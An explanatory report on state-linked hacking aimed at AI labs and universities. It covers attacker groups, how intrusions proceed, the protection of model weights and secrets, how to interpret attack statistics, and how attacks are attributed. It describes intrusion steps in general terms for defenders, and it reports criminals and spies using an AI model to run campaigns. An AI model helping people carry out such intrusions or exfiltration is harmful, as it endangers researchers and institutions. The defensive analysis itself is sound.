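# State hacking and AI research: the attackers, the record of espionage and the protection it calls for

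## State hacking groups and what they want from AI research

Governments hack foreign computer networks to read secrets, prepare sabotage and, especially in North Korea's case, raise money. Their targets include universities, public research institutes and AI companies, meaning firms that train their own advanced models, such as OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. These organizations hold knowledge that is expensive to produce but can be copied for very little money.

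An *attack* is any hostile attempt on a computer system, including a phishing email (a message meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or running a program) that nobody opens. An *intrusion* is an attack that gains unauthorised access. A university can receive thousands of attacks in a month without an intrusion.

### Who the hackers are

A *state-linked group* is a set of hackers that a government employs, pays, directs or tolerates. Outsiders usually infer the link from technical traces and intelligence, and prosecutors seldom prove it in court.

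In the simplest case, the hackers are government staff. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* identifies the people who hacked the US Democratic National Committee in 2016 as Russian intelligence officers. It also identifies members of China's People's Liberation Army as the hackers who hid inside American critical infrastructure, ready to disrupt it in a crisis over Taiwan. Both governments deny involvement.

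Contractors do part of the work too. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, with breaking into computers for China's police and intelligence ministries, and sometimes on their own initiative. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025), which draws on signals from the company's products and customers, describes Chinese state groups as relying increasingly on outside organisations to find software flaws, write malicious programs and run the covert networks that hide where an attack comes from. The report's evidence is weaker for Iran, whose espionage groups include Charming Kitten. The methods of certain Iranian groups have become more alike, and shared contractors are one of several possible explanations.

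States use criminals when it suits them. Microsoft saw Russian state groups hand parts of their operations to outsiders, take over criminals' infrastructure and use common criminal tools instead of writing their own. A crude break-in therefore does not prove that the attacker was an ordinary criminal.

North Korea's state hacking groups steal cryptocurrency. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft for the first time saw one of them join a ransomware scheme, in which intruders typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Over more than a decade, the country has also placed tens of thousands of remote IT workers with employers around the world, and they send home hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These workers are *insiders*, people who misuse legitimate access, so they don't need to break in.

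Western security firms publish much less about hacking by the United States and its allies. *microsoft threat actor naming*, a copy of Microsoft's list of group names, includes a family name for American groups, "Tornado". Documents that the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a British operation inside Belgacom, then Belgium's main telephone company. In 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which the agency has not confirmed. Counts based on Western firms' reports will tend to miss operations like these.

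### Why one group has several names

A security firm sees mainly its own customers' machines. It groups break-ins that share tools, servers or habits into a cluster, names the cluster, and works out only later, if ever, who is behind it. A second firm with other customers may see only part of the same activity, or see it mixed with something else, and gives it a different name. Reports variously call one Russian group Cozy Bear, APT29, UNC2452 and Midnight Blizzard. CrowdStrike (2025), the American security firm that uses the animal names, announced on 2 June 2025 that it would match its list against Microsoft's. The two companies had by then matched more than 80 groups, though CrowdStrike thinks a single naming standard is impractical.

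Microsoft's names are the easiest to decode because the second word gives the country. Typhoon stands for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea, while "Storm" with a four-digit number marks a cluster that analysts have not yet attributed. Microsoft's current table lists the former Storm-0558 as Antique Typhoon and gives its origin as China.

Just Security objects that the colourful names serve the firms' marketing and leave the public unsure who did what. Readers may also count one group twice, because reports that use different names may describe the same group.

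### Espionage, sabotage and crime for profit

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon have similar names but different purposes. According to Just Security, Salt Typhoon collects intelligence from large American telephone companies. This is espionage, in which the intruder copies information and hopes that nobody notices. Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt infrastructure, which is sabotage. A third category, crime for profit, covers extortion, fraud and theft of money.

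In Microsoft's 2025 data, most state activity was espionage against traditional intelligence targets, which the company says include research and academia. A minority of state attacks sought proprietary information for economic advantage, and even fewer aimed at sabotage or ransom. Most intruders that an ordinary organisation faces, however, are after money. Across all types of attacker, in cases where Microsoft's incident responders could establish a motive, extortion accounted for 33% and espionage alone for 4%. Another 37% were data theft, a category that may include some espionage.

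The attackers' purpose can also change after the break-in. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), an Italian news agency's summary of Microsoft's 2026 report, describes how the four states tend to gain lasting, hidden access first. They can later use that access for spying or destruction, so a victim who finds an intruder quietly reading files cannot rule out sabotage.

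### How an intrusion unfolds

Attacks tend to follow the same steps whatever their purpose. The attackers first choose a target and find out who works there. A laboratory's staff pages and publications are a good place to start. If the laboratory is well guarded, they may first go after somebody it trusts. Microsoft noticed Russian groups targeting smaller businesses, and suspects that the groups use these businesses as a way into larger organisations.

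Next they have to get in, which they can do by deceiving a person, signing in with a stolen password, or exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Of the intrusions that Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026, 23% began with phishing and 24% with an exploit against a public-facing program, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

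Most exploited flaws are old ones that the victim has not yet repaired. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when attackers first use it. Even a careful laboratory is exposed to zero-days, but they are expensive. A researcher may earn $10,000 for reporting a flaw to a company's reward programme and, by Microsoft's estimate, over $100,000 for selling the same exploit to a firm that hacks for hire. The price has so far favoured attackers with a state budget. Microsoft now expects that flaw-finding AI tools may let well-funded attackers stockpile zero-days.

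The first machine intruders break into is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network. They look for more passwords, ideally an administrator's, and use each new account to reach systems that the last one could not open. Help Net Security reports that attackers gathered further credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account.

Then they collect the material they want and send it out of the network. A few documents can pass unnoticed in a day's ordinary traffic, but a very large file takes time and bandwidth to send, so defenders are more likely to detect it. Insiders can reduce that risk by removing material slowly. Microsoft warns that tools that flag large transfers often miss employees who do this.

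### What AI research holds

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concentrates on weights because they embody every costly ingredient of a model. It also drew up a five-step scale of protection for them. Training the 2023 models GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million and Google nearly $200 million, and a thief would pay none of that. The size of the file gives some protection, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed.

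*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), divides them by when they apply. Some improve the training itself, such as a new model design or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model that has already been trained, or make it cheaper to run. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but a valuable idea can be much smaller. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

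The two assets therefore need different protection. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers and let most staff use the model without access to the file. It cannot restrict a research method in the same way, because its researchers know the method and discuss it every day.

| Asset | Where it sits | Rough size | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Servers that train the model or answer users; backups | Terabytes for a leading model | Engineers who train and run the model |
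| Algorithmic secrets | Code, documents, chat messages, slides, people's memories | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Researchers, engineers, some managers |
| Source code | Shared code stores and developers' own machines | Megabytes to gigabytes | Most of the technical staff |
| Training data | Large storage systems; much of it also on the public web | By rumour, over 10 terabytes for GPT-4 | Data teams and outside suppliers |
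| Chip designs | The chip designer and its contract manufacturer | Gigabytes to terabytes | Design teams, toolmakers, the manufacturer |
| Unpublished papers | Laptops, shared writing services, journals' submission systems | Megabytes | Co-authors, reviewers and whoever they consult |
| Emails of researchers and policy advisers | Mail servers, often in a commercial cloud | Gigabytes per mailbox | The owner, administrators, anyone with the password |

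Some of these are less exclusive than they look. AI companies scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so a thief mainly saves the labour of selecting and cleaning it. The secrecy of an unpublished paper is valuable only until the paper is published. Chip designs matter to AI companies that develop their own processors, but suppliers also hold the files, and the companies do not control those suppliers' security.

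Email is the asset outsiders most easily underrate. It contains drafts, passwords and informal discussion of what has worked, and policy advisers' email also contains what a government is about to decide. A spy interested in export controls on chips may learn more from an adviser's mailbox than from a laboratory's code. Microsoft lists any organisation concerned with East Asian policy, including universities, as a priority for North Korean groups.

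### Why a university is easier to enter

Universities are hard to secure because students and visitors come and go every year, departments run their own computers, and many accounts still need only a password. Microsoft gives similar reasons for why research and academic organisations drew 52% of the "password spray" attempts it observed, in which attackers try likely passwords against very many accounts. Between December 2024 and May 2025, it saw signs of compromised accounts at 4,647 research and academic organisations, compared with 841 in services, the next sector. These are absolute numbers, so they depend partly on how many customers Microsoft has in each sector.

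A university account is useful even to an intruder who wants nothing from the university, because people answer mail from a real professor's address. Iranian groups have also abused Microsoft's cloud subscriptions for students, which gave them cheap, disposable machines for their operations.

An AI company has fewer people to admit than a university and can impose rules that a faculty would refuse, such as compulsory company laptops and locked-down servers. In 2024, RAND recommended that leading AI companies cut the number of people with access to weights and hold all copies on a few monitored systems, but it found that the companies had not yet fully implemented the measures it considered urgent. Even good practice may not stop a determined state. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle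 alone. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to such companies, an interest the paper discloses. Universities are easier targets but usually hold less valuable material. They have early ideas, code and correspondence, while companies hold the weights of the most advanced models.

### The questions to answer

Someone who has to judge the threat to a particular laboratory needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

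1. How many attacks do research institutions face, and what exactly do the published figures count?
2. Who is behind a given attack, and how good is the evidence?
3. What have state-linked groups taken from universities and research institutes?
4. What have intruders and insiders taken from AI companies?
5. How much can a rival copy without breaking in, by training its own model on another model's answers (*distillation*)?
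6. How much does AI help the attackers?
7. What would a state gain from a stolen model, and what harm could it do by tampering with one?
8. Which level of protection does the laboratory need, and how can anyone check that it has it?
9. What does stronger protection cost, in money and in slower research, and who should provide it?

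## How to read the figures on rising cyber attacks

Nobody counts all cyber attacks, so nobody knows how much their number has grown since 2016. The published figures come from security firms, police forces, surveys of victims, and researchers who collect news of state operations, and each source covers only some of the attacks. A British government survey has yearly figures for universities, starting in 2020. Nearly every university in recent editions noticed at least one attack a year, but the survey does not show that attacks are becoming more frequent.

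### What each kind of source counts

In a victim survey, interviewers ask a sample of organisations what they have noticed. The main volume of *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. "Breach or attack" covers anything from a phishing email that nobody opened to ransomware. A narrower measure, cyber crime as British law and police counting rules define it, affected 19% of businesses. DSIT estimates that businesses suffered 5.19 million such crimes in a year, of which only about 70,000 were not phishing. The choice of figure can therefore make the threat look large or small. The usual damage is small. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive attack at £0, and only about one in twenty put it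 at £4,000 or more.

Police figures depend on victims reporting attacks. In the same survey, only 40% of affected businesses reported their worst incident to anyone outside the organisation, so the police heard about at most 40% of those incidents. The yearly total of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center also depends on reporting, so it can rise because attacks increase or because more victims complain.

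Security firms count what their products record, and the amount recorded grows with their business. Microsoft processed over 100 trillion security signals a day according to its 2025 report, and Microsoft (2026) gives over 165 trillion for the following year, about 65% more. A signal is any piece of security data from a device, account or service, harmless or not, so these totals are not counts of attacks. Between the two reports, the number of new malicious files that the company blocked each day rose by only about 4%, from about 4.5 million to 4.7 million. Its daily detections of risky account activity fell by 18%, from 38 million to 31 million, but neither these detections nor the blocked files are counts of attacks.

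Firms also publish figures on the intrusions they investigate. Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from the company's own investigators and many partners. Unlike many other reports, it usefully separates incidents from breaches, in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised person. But the contributors change between editions, so a jump in education cases may only mean that a new partner works with many schools.

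Academics and think tanks keep lists of state operations, with different rules for what goes in:

- The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks publicly known operations since 2005 that it believes a state sponsored.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, lists "significant" incidents since 2006. These are attacks on government agencies and on defence and technology companies, plus crimes with losses above a million dollars.
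- The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), run by a group of European research institutes, covers incidents with a political dimension and records who attributed them.
- The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, an academic project, covers incidents between pairs of rival states.

A quiet theft from a university could appear in one of these lists and be missing from the others. If the hackers worked for a friendly government, it would not belong in the Dyadic dataset. The lists also depend on somebody making the operation public and linking it to a state. Leaked documents tied Britain to the intrusion at Belgacom, for example, and without them the intrusion might not appear in a list of state-sponsored operations. Many operations come to light years later, so the entries for the most recent years are always incomplete. The lists are good for finding cases and for studying how governments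 accuse each other, but growth in the number of entries is weak evidence that operations are becoming more common.

| Source | What it counts | What can raise the figure when attacks stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Organisations that noticed an attack | Better monitoring, a broader question |
| Police complaints | Victims who complain | Publicity, an easier way to report |
| Security firm's product data | Events on customers' systems | More customers, new detection rules |
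| Investigated cases | Intrusions that experts examined | More clients or contributing firms |
| Lists of state operations | Operations that became public | More press coverage, more governments willing to accuse |

### The British survey of universities

The business survey began in 2016 and added universities four years later. The early editions are of limited use. DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2020* (2020), from the ministry that ran the survey before DSIT, groups 27 universities with eight further education colleges, which mostly teach vocational courses. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021 Education Annex* (2021) covers 28 universities, a sample it describes as too small to be statistically reliable. DCMS's *Educational institutions findings annex* (2022) is the first edition to give a margin of error for universities. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches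 survey 2023* (2023), 31 of the 52 universities selected themselves by responding to an open link that two sector bodies sent to their members.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Sample | Noticed an attack in the past year | Noticed one at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Oct–Dec 2019 | 27 universities, 8 colleges | 80% | 54% |
| 2021 | Oct 2020–Jan 2021 | 28 universities | 26 of 28 (93%) | No comparable figure |
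| 2022 | Oct 2021–Jan 2022 | 37 universities | 92% | 62% |
| 2023 | Sept 2022–Jan 2023 | 52 universities | 85% | 50% |
| 2024 (new wording) | Sept 2023–Jan 2024 | 31 universities | 97% | 43% |
| 2025 | Aug–Dec 2024 | 32 universities | 91% | 34% |
| 2025/2026 | Aug–Dec 2025 | 49 universities | 98% | 29% |

Up to 2024, the last column is a share of only those institutions that noticed any attack. The base for the final two editions is less clear, but this makes little difference because nearly all universities noticed one.

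DSIT changed its questions partway through the series, in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* (2024), so it advises against comparing the newer figures with the older ones. In the 2024 survey, interviewers explicitly asked respondents to include events that had not affected them. They also asked whether malicious software had "targeted" the organisation's devices, while earlier interviewers had asked whether it had "infected" them.

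The effect of ignoring this advice is easiest to see among businesses. The share that noticed an attack fell from 46% in 2020 to 39% in 2021 and 2022, and 32% in 2023. After the wording changed, it was 50%, then 43% in each of the next two editions. The only rise in seven editions came with the new wording, and nobody can say how much of it was real. The falls may not be real either. In 2021 the UK government suspected that organisations were monitoring less because staff had moved to remote work, and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* (2023) suggests that managers of small firms had come to see security as less of a priority and were logging fewer attacks.

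#### Whether the rise from 91% to 98% is real

The latest two editions used the same method, so their university figures are at least comparable. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that 91% of 32 universities, or 29, had noticed a breach or attack. The education annex to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 98% of 49, or 48, had. If two of the three universities that noticed nothing in the earlier sample had each spotted a single phishing email, the earlier figure would have been 97%, almost the same as the later one.

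DSIT gives margins of error of up to 15.7 percentage points for the earlier sample and 11.9 for the later one. Those margins apply to answers near 50% and are narrower near 100%, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 30% chance of a split at least this uneven if the true share had stayed the same. Researchers conventionally want less than 5% before they call a difference significant. Each sample covers a fair part of the UK's roughly 175 higher education institutions, which makes it slightly more precise than the test assumes, but the difference is still not statistically significant.

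DSIT describes the two university figures as statistically similar, but the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2026) used the word "surge" about the education sector. The word has some basis for secondary schools, where the share rose significantly, from 60% to 73%, in samples of more than 200.

The comparison with businesses is much more reliable, though the gap between 98% of universities and 43% of businesses exaggerates the difference. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and a university is closer in size to a large company. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 69% had noticed an attack. The figure for universities is still far higher, and sampling error cannot explain the difference. Some of it may come from better monitoring, since 96% of the universities used security monitoring tools.

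#### How much of it was only phishing

DSIT reports that 51% of businesses that had noticed any attack had seen only phishing, up from 45% a year earlier. No such figure exists for universities, but the education annex gives enough data to calculate an upper limit for universities and further education colleges combined. It groups them because too few colleges took part to report them separately. Of the 77 affected institutions, 96% had seen phishing and 79% had seen somebody impersonate the institution or its staff. That 79% had seen more than phishing, so at most 21% can have seen phishing alone.

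That makes colleges and universities look worse off than businesses, but impersonation is often just another fraudulent email. Malicious software is a better sign of a more serious attack. It had targeted 51% of the affected institutions, so at most 49% had seen nothing worse than deceptive messages. These are shares of institutions, and phishing must be far more dominant among individual attacks, as it is in the business figures.

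Intrusions were much rarer. Of the affected colleges and universities, 17% had outsiders gain unauthorised access to their files or networks, and 23% had accounts or systems compromised and used for illicit purposes. These two figures are more informative than the 98% for a laboratory worried about theft.

#### A rise that comes from the mix of institutions

The annex describes several kinds of attack on colleges and universities as becoming more prevalent. Impersonation rose from 68% to 79% of affected institutions, and malicious software from 42% to 51%. But the combined group went from 44 colleges and 29 universities in the earlier edition to 29 colleges and 48 universities in the later one. Universities report more kinds of attack than colleges do, so the average would have gone up even if no institution had experienced anything new.

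In the 2024 edition, the last to separate colleges from universities, malicious software had targeted 32% of affected colleges and 77% of affected universities. Applying those rates to the mix of institutions in the two later samples gives about 50% for the first and 60% for the second. The change in the mix could therefore account for the whole nine-point rise in malicious software. It would explain only about three of the 11 points for impersonation, but a rise of 11 points is within sampling error for samples of 73 and 77 institutions.

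Unauthorised access by outsiders rose from 5% to 17%, or from four institutions to 13. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 4%, just under the usual 5% threshold. But the change in the mix may explain four or five of the 12 percentage points, and in a table with a dozen categories, one can easily pass the threshold by chance. The next edition should show whether this is a trend.

#### Fewer weekly attacks

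While the headline figure has risen, the share of affected universities that notice attacks every week has fallen from 62% in 2022 to 29% in the latest edition. The fall is too large to be due to chance. The broader wording introduced in 2024 does not explain it, since that should have raised the share.

The most likely explanation is that universities have stopped counting much of what their filters block. In DSIT's interviews, some IT staff considered phishing so routine that they no longer recorded how much they received. One university specialist was unconcerned by 3,000 phishing emails as long as the system stopped them. It is also possible that there really are fewer attacks that deserve attention, and the survey data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

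### How better detection looks like more attacks

The number of attacks in a report is a product of three things:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share detected × share reported

Suppose that 400 attacks hit a university every year. In the first year, its security team detects 20% of them and records 80. The university then buys better monitoring, and in the second year the team detects 40% and records 160. The annual report will show twice as many attacks, although the actual number has not changed. If the team also passes on 60% of its recorded cases to a national body, up from 50%, the national figure for this university rises from 40 to 96, an increase of 140%.

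Surveys that ask whether an organisation noticed any attack at all behave differently. If *n* attacks reach an organisation in a year and it detects each with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it notices at least one is:

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With ten attacks and a detection rate of 10%, the chance of detecting at least one attack is 65%. Doubling the detection rate raises it to 89% without any additional attack. With 40 attacks and a detection rate of 10%, the chance is already above 98%, and doubling the number of attacks adds less than two percentage points. British universities appear to be in this last position, so attacks on them could double or fall by a third and the headline figure would hardly change.

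Detection at universities seems to have improved. Between the last two editions, the share that used or invested in threat intelligence (information about current attackers and their methods) rose from 72% to 92%, and the share that monitored users' activity rose from 78% to 94%. But the share that tested staff with exercises such as mock phishing fell from 94% to 71%. Large businesses told DSIT's interviewers that phishing was increasing, but DSIT could not establish whether they were receiving more of it or had bought software better at spotting it.

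Poor detection has the opposite effect and lowers the count. According to *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's latest report by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, intrusions in several sectors took longer to detect or stop than before. This makes intrusions that began near the end of the reporting year more likely to be missing from that year's count. Espionage is affected most, because spies try to stay hidden, while extortionists have to contact their victims.

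### What Microsoft's percentages can and cannot show

Articles on this subject probably quote Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* more than any other source. Its 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the report's ranking of sectors, in which government agencies and services accounted for 27% of attacks, information technology for 17%, and research and academia for 14%.

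A sector's share of attacks can rise because it suffers more attacks or because others suffer fewer. Government's share rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%, so the share of all other sectors fell from 83% to 73%. This doesn't show that the other sectors became safer, because if total attacks grew by 20%, attacks on those sectors still grew by about 6%. A sector's share also depends on which events are counted. In the 2025 report, research and academia's share was 52% when only password-spray attempts were counted.

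#### Why the sector share and the espionage share do not multiply

The 4% for pure espionage comes from the 2025 edition, and Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) compares it with at least 52% for extortion and ransomware together. Espionage against research can't be reliably estimated by multiplying the 4% by the sector's 14% share, which would give about half a percent of all attacks.

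Multiplying the two percentages is unsound because they come from different years and describe different sets of events. The sector share covers activity that Microsoft recorded, while the motives come from incidents that its responders investigated. Even if both described the same 1,000 incidents, multiplying them would assume that spies choose their targets without regard to sector. Of those 1,000 incidents, 140 would be at research institutions and 40 would be pure espionage, but anywhere from none to all 40 of the espionage incidents could be at research institutions. From the two shares alone, we could conclude only that espionage made up between 0% and 29% of the incidents at research institutions.

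The 4% probably understates espionage's share even of the incidents it covers, because spies, unlike extortionists, don't leave a ransom note that reveals their motive. As a hypothetical example, if investigators could establish the motive in 90% of criminal cases but only 30% of espionage cases, espionage could make up 12% of all cases but only about 4% of those with a known motive.

#### The rise in phishing

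In Microsoft's 2026 edition, 23% of investigated intrusions began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier, as Help Net Security reports, and 24% began with an exploit, up from 15%. Both are shares of intrusions that had already succeeded, so they show how attackers got in but don't measure how often they tried.

Part of the increase in phishing may come from how cases were classified. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that "social engineering", which means deceiving people to get access, fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so Microsoft must be counting the two separately, and an investigator could reasonably put some cases under either heading. Together they rose from 22% to 30%, an increase of 8 percentage points, which is half the increase for phishing alone.

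The British survey does not suggest that more organisations are receiving phishing emails. The share of all businesses that noticed any fell from 42% in 2023/2024 to 38% in 2025/2026. This does not contradict Microsoft, because a similar number of organisations may be receiving phishing emails that work more often. The section on hackers' use of AI covers whether AI is making these emails more convincing.

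### CrowdStrike's 58%

In June 2026, CrowdStrike reported that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology companies. This figure is a share at one point in time, so it does not show whether Chinese hacking is growing or shrinking.

Suppose the firm sees 100 state-sponsored intrusions in one year, 58 of them from China-linked groups. The next year, China-linked groups again carry out 58, but Russian and North Korean groups turn to other targets and the total falls to 80. The Chinese share rises to 72.5%, although Chinese activity has not changed. If instead every country doubles its intrusions, the share stays at 58% while the number of Chinese intrusions rises from 58 to 116.

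The 58% also depends on which intrusions are counted. CrowdStrike is unlikely to have many customers in China, so American operations against Chinese technology firms would hardly appear. An intrusion counts as state-sponsored only once analysts have linked it to a state, and they recognise familiar groups more easily. "Technology companies" is also a much wider category than companies that train advanced AI models. The figure is reasonable evidence that, among the state-linked groups a Western technology company faces, Chinese ones deserve the most attention. It does not show how likely an intrusion is, or whether the danger has increased.

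### The interest in large numbers

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell protection against the attacks they count, and Verizon sells security services too. This commercial interest is more likely to influence which figures they put in headlines and how they describe them than to lead them to invent data. For example, Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025), a short version of the *Digital Defense Report* for officials, describes a "surge" in state-sponsored activity and a notable expansion into communications, research and academia. The next sentence describes these expansions as "mostly within expected scope and volume". Both statements may be true, but a reader who stops after the first will get the wrong impression.

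Victims have interests too. A university's security team can use a rising number of attacks to ask for a larger budget, while its management may prefer to keep a serious intrusion quiet. The British government has no product to sell. The research company Ipsos carries out its survey, and outsiders can check the survey's claims because the methods and sample sizes are published. Security firms seldom publish enough for outsiders to check their figures. A firm's figure deserves more trust when it goes against the firm's interest, as the 4% for espionage does by making state hackers look like a minor problem for most customers.

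### Which rises hold up

| Claim | Does it hold? | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More UK universities notice attacks than a year earlier (91% to 98%) | No | The difference is within sampling error |
| More UK secondary schools notice attacks (60% to 73%) | Yes | Better detection could explain it |
| More UK businesses notice attacks than in 2020 | No | The only jump came with a new question |
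| More intruders get in by phishing (7% to 23% of Microsoft's cases) | Partly | Labels may have shifted; it is a share, not a count |
| More intruders get in by exploiting internet-facing programs (15% to 24%) | Yes, among Microsoft's cases | Its mix of clients may have changed |
| Government draws a larger share of attacks (17% to 27%) | Yes, in Microsoft's data | The number of attacks on other sectors may have risen too |
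| China-linked groups attack technology companies more than before | Not shown | 58% is a share in a single report |

None of these rows covers state espionage against research institutions, because no source measures it over time. The British survey has no question about who the attacker was. In its interviews from winter 2022/23, one university specialist expected more attempts to get at the university's research but had not seen any yet, and another considered research theft a separate problem from cyber security. The closest thing to a trend is Microsoft's remarks about an expansion into research and academia, but they come without a published count. State-linked groups may well be attacking research more than they did in 2016, but the evidence has to come from individual cases, and its strength depends on how reliably each attack was attributed.

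## How an attack is traced to a government, and how far to trust the finding

An attribution can be right at one level and wrong at the next. Investigators may know which program copied a professor's mailbox, have a fair idea of which group uses that program, and only be guessing who pays the group. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, call these levels tactical, operational and strategic, and describe attribution as an effort to reduce uncertainty at each. The strategic level is the least technical, and Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones.

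No international standard sets how much evidence an attribution needs. In a paper for Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, Mueller notes that attributions often rest on limited evidence and the accuser's reputation. Readers therefore need to know what kinds of evidence exist and how each can mislead.

### The clues and how they mislead

Investigators usually start with the attackers' tools. If the same unpublished program is found in two break-ins, the same people probably carried out both, or two groups share their software. This clue loses most of its value once the program becomes public. In 2016 and 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to belong to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and anyone could then use them.

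A leak can also help investigators. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) describes how Pangu Lab, a Chinese security laboratory, matched an intrusion it noticed in 2013 to the tools that leaked later. A copycat could hardly have used the tools before they leaked, but outsiders have to trust the laboratory's date for the intrusion. Attackers can forge the traces in a program too. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data copied from a North Korean group's work, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

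Investigators also examine the servers used in an attack. An internet address that appears in two attacks connects them, and rental records may lead to a customer. But attackers route their traffic through hijacked machines in other countries, sometimes those of other hackers, so the last address in the chain is weak evidence of where they are. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had taken over servers and tools belonging to Iranian hackers, which meant that a victim who traced the traffic would have blamed Iran.

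Logs show when the attackers typed commands, and a pattern of office hours suggests a time zone. But many countries share each time zone, and hackers may prefer to work when the victim's administrators are asleep. Keyboard settings, spelling and comments in the code may reveal what language the attackers speak, but not which country employs them, and anyone can change a setting or paste in a foreign phrase. AI models that write fluently in many languages make language an even weaker clue.

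The choice of targets shows which governments would benefit from an attack, but there are often many. In early 2020, nearly every government wanted research on COVID-19 vaccines, so the theft of such research ruled out almost none of them. Targets are more informative when they form a combination that only one government would care about.

Operators also make mistakes, such as reusing a nickname or connecting once without hiding their IP address. These mistakes can identify a person by name, which tools rarely do. Because a planted mistake looks much like a real one, a mistake is stronger evidence if it leads to records the attacker could not have written, such as those of a bank or telephone company.

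Intercepted communications can show an official giving an order, which the technical clues cannot. Agencies seldom publish them in full, because doing so would reveal how they listen. The public gets extracts that the accuser has chosen and translated. Even a genuine message may be untrue, since a contractor has a reason to exaggerate successes to a client.

Court evidence is the easiest kind to overrate. An American indictment means that a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side, found enough reason to bring charges. A conviction at trial is much stronger evidence, because the defence can challenge the prosecution's case. But most people charged with hacking for a foreign state never appear in court, including the Iranians accused in the Mabna Institute campaign against universities.

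An attacker can easily fake one clue but will find it hard to keep a whole false identity consistent for months. In *Six signals for threat attribution*, Zeltser therefore recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, including who the victims are, the attackers' methods, their servers and traces of their identity. A false flag, which is evidence planted to incriminate somebody else, can succeed even if it doesn't fool the experts. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, suggests that the aim may be to make the public doubt all attributions, so that governments find it harder to respond.

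### Skill no longer points to a state

Investigators used to treat a highly skilled attack as a sign of a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. In the company's cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a state espionage operator, several criminals and a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. The company argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

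Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they show that individuals can now work at this level, but not how often they do. The company also sells the AI model involved, though reporting that criminals have used it effectively is unlikely to help sell it. Russian state groups also use common criminal tools, so neither high nor low skill is now a reliable sign of whether a government is behind an attack.

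The distinction between sophisticated and unsophisticated attackers was questionable even before AI models could do much of the work of an attack. Guerrero-Saade (2018) criticised it in *Draw me like one of your French APTs*, partly because it had become a way of deciding whether the victim deserved blame. A university that has lost data therefore has a reason to call its attacker sophisticated.

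### What a shared tool proves: an invented example

Suppose that either group A or group B broke into a laboratory, and that investigators at first think them equally likely. All the numbers here are invented. The investigators find a tool that A uses in 80% of its operations and B in 10%. If each group had carried out 100 such intrusions, the tool would appear in 80 of A's and 10 of B's, so the probability that A is responsible is:

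80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 89%

Then somebody publishes the tool, and B starts using it in 60% of its operations. The same discovery now gives:

80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

Attributing the attack to A is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, even though the investigators have found exactly the same file. An analyst who still thinks of the file as "A's tool" will be far too confident in that attribution.

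The result also depends on how often each group attacks laboratories like this one. If B were responsible for nine in ten such attacks, the original 80% and 10% would make A only 47% likely to be the culprit. The calculation assumes that the culprit is either A or B. If a third group is also using the tool, both percentages for A are too high.

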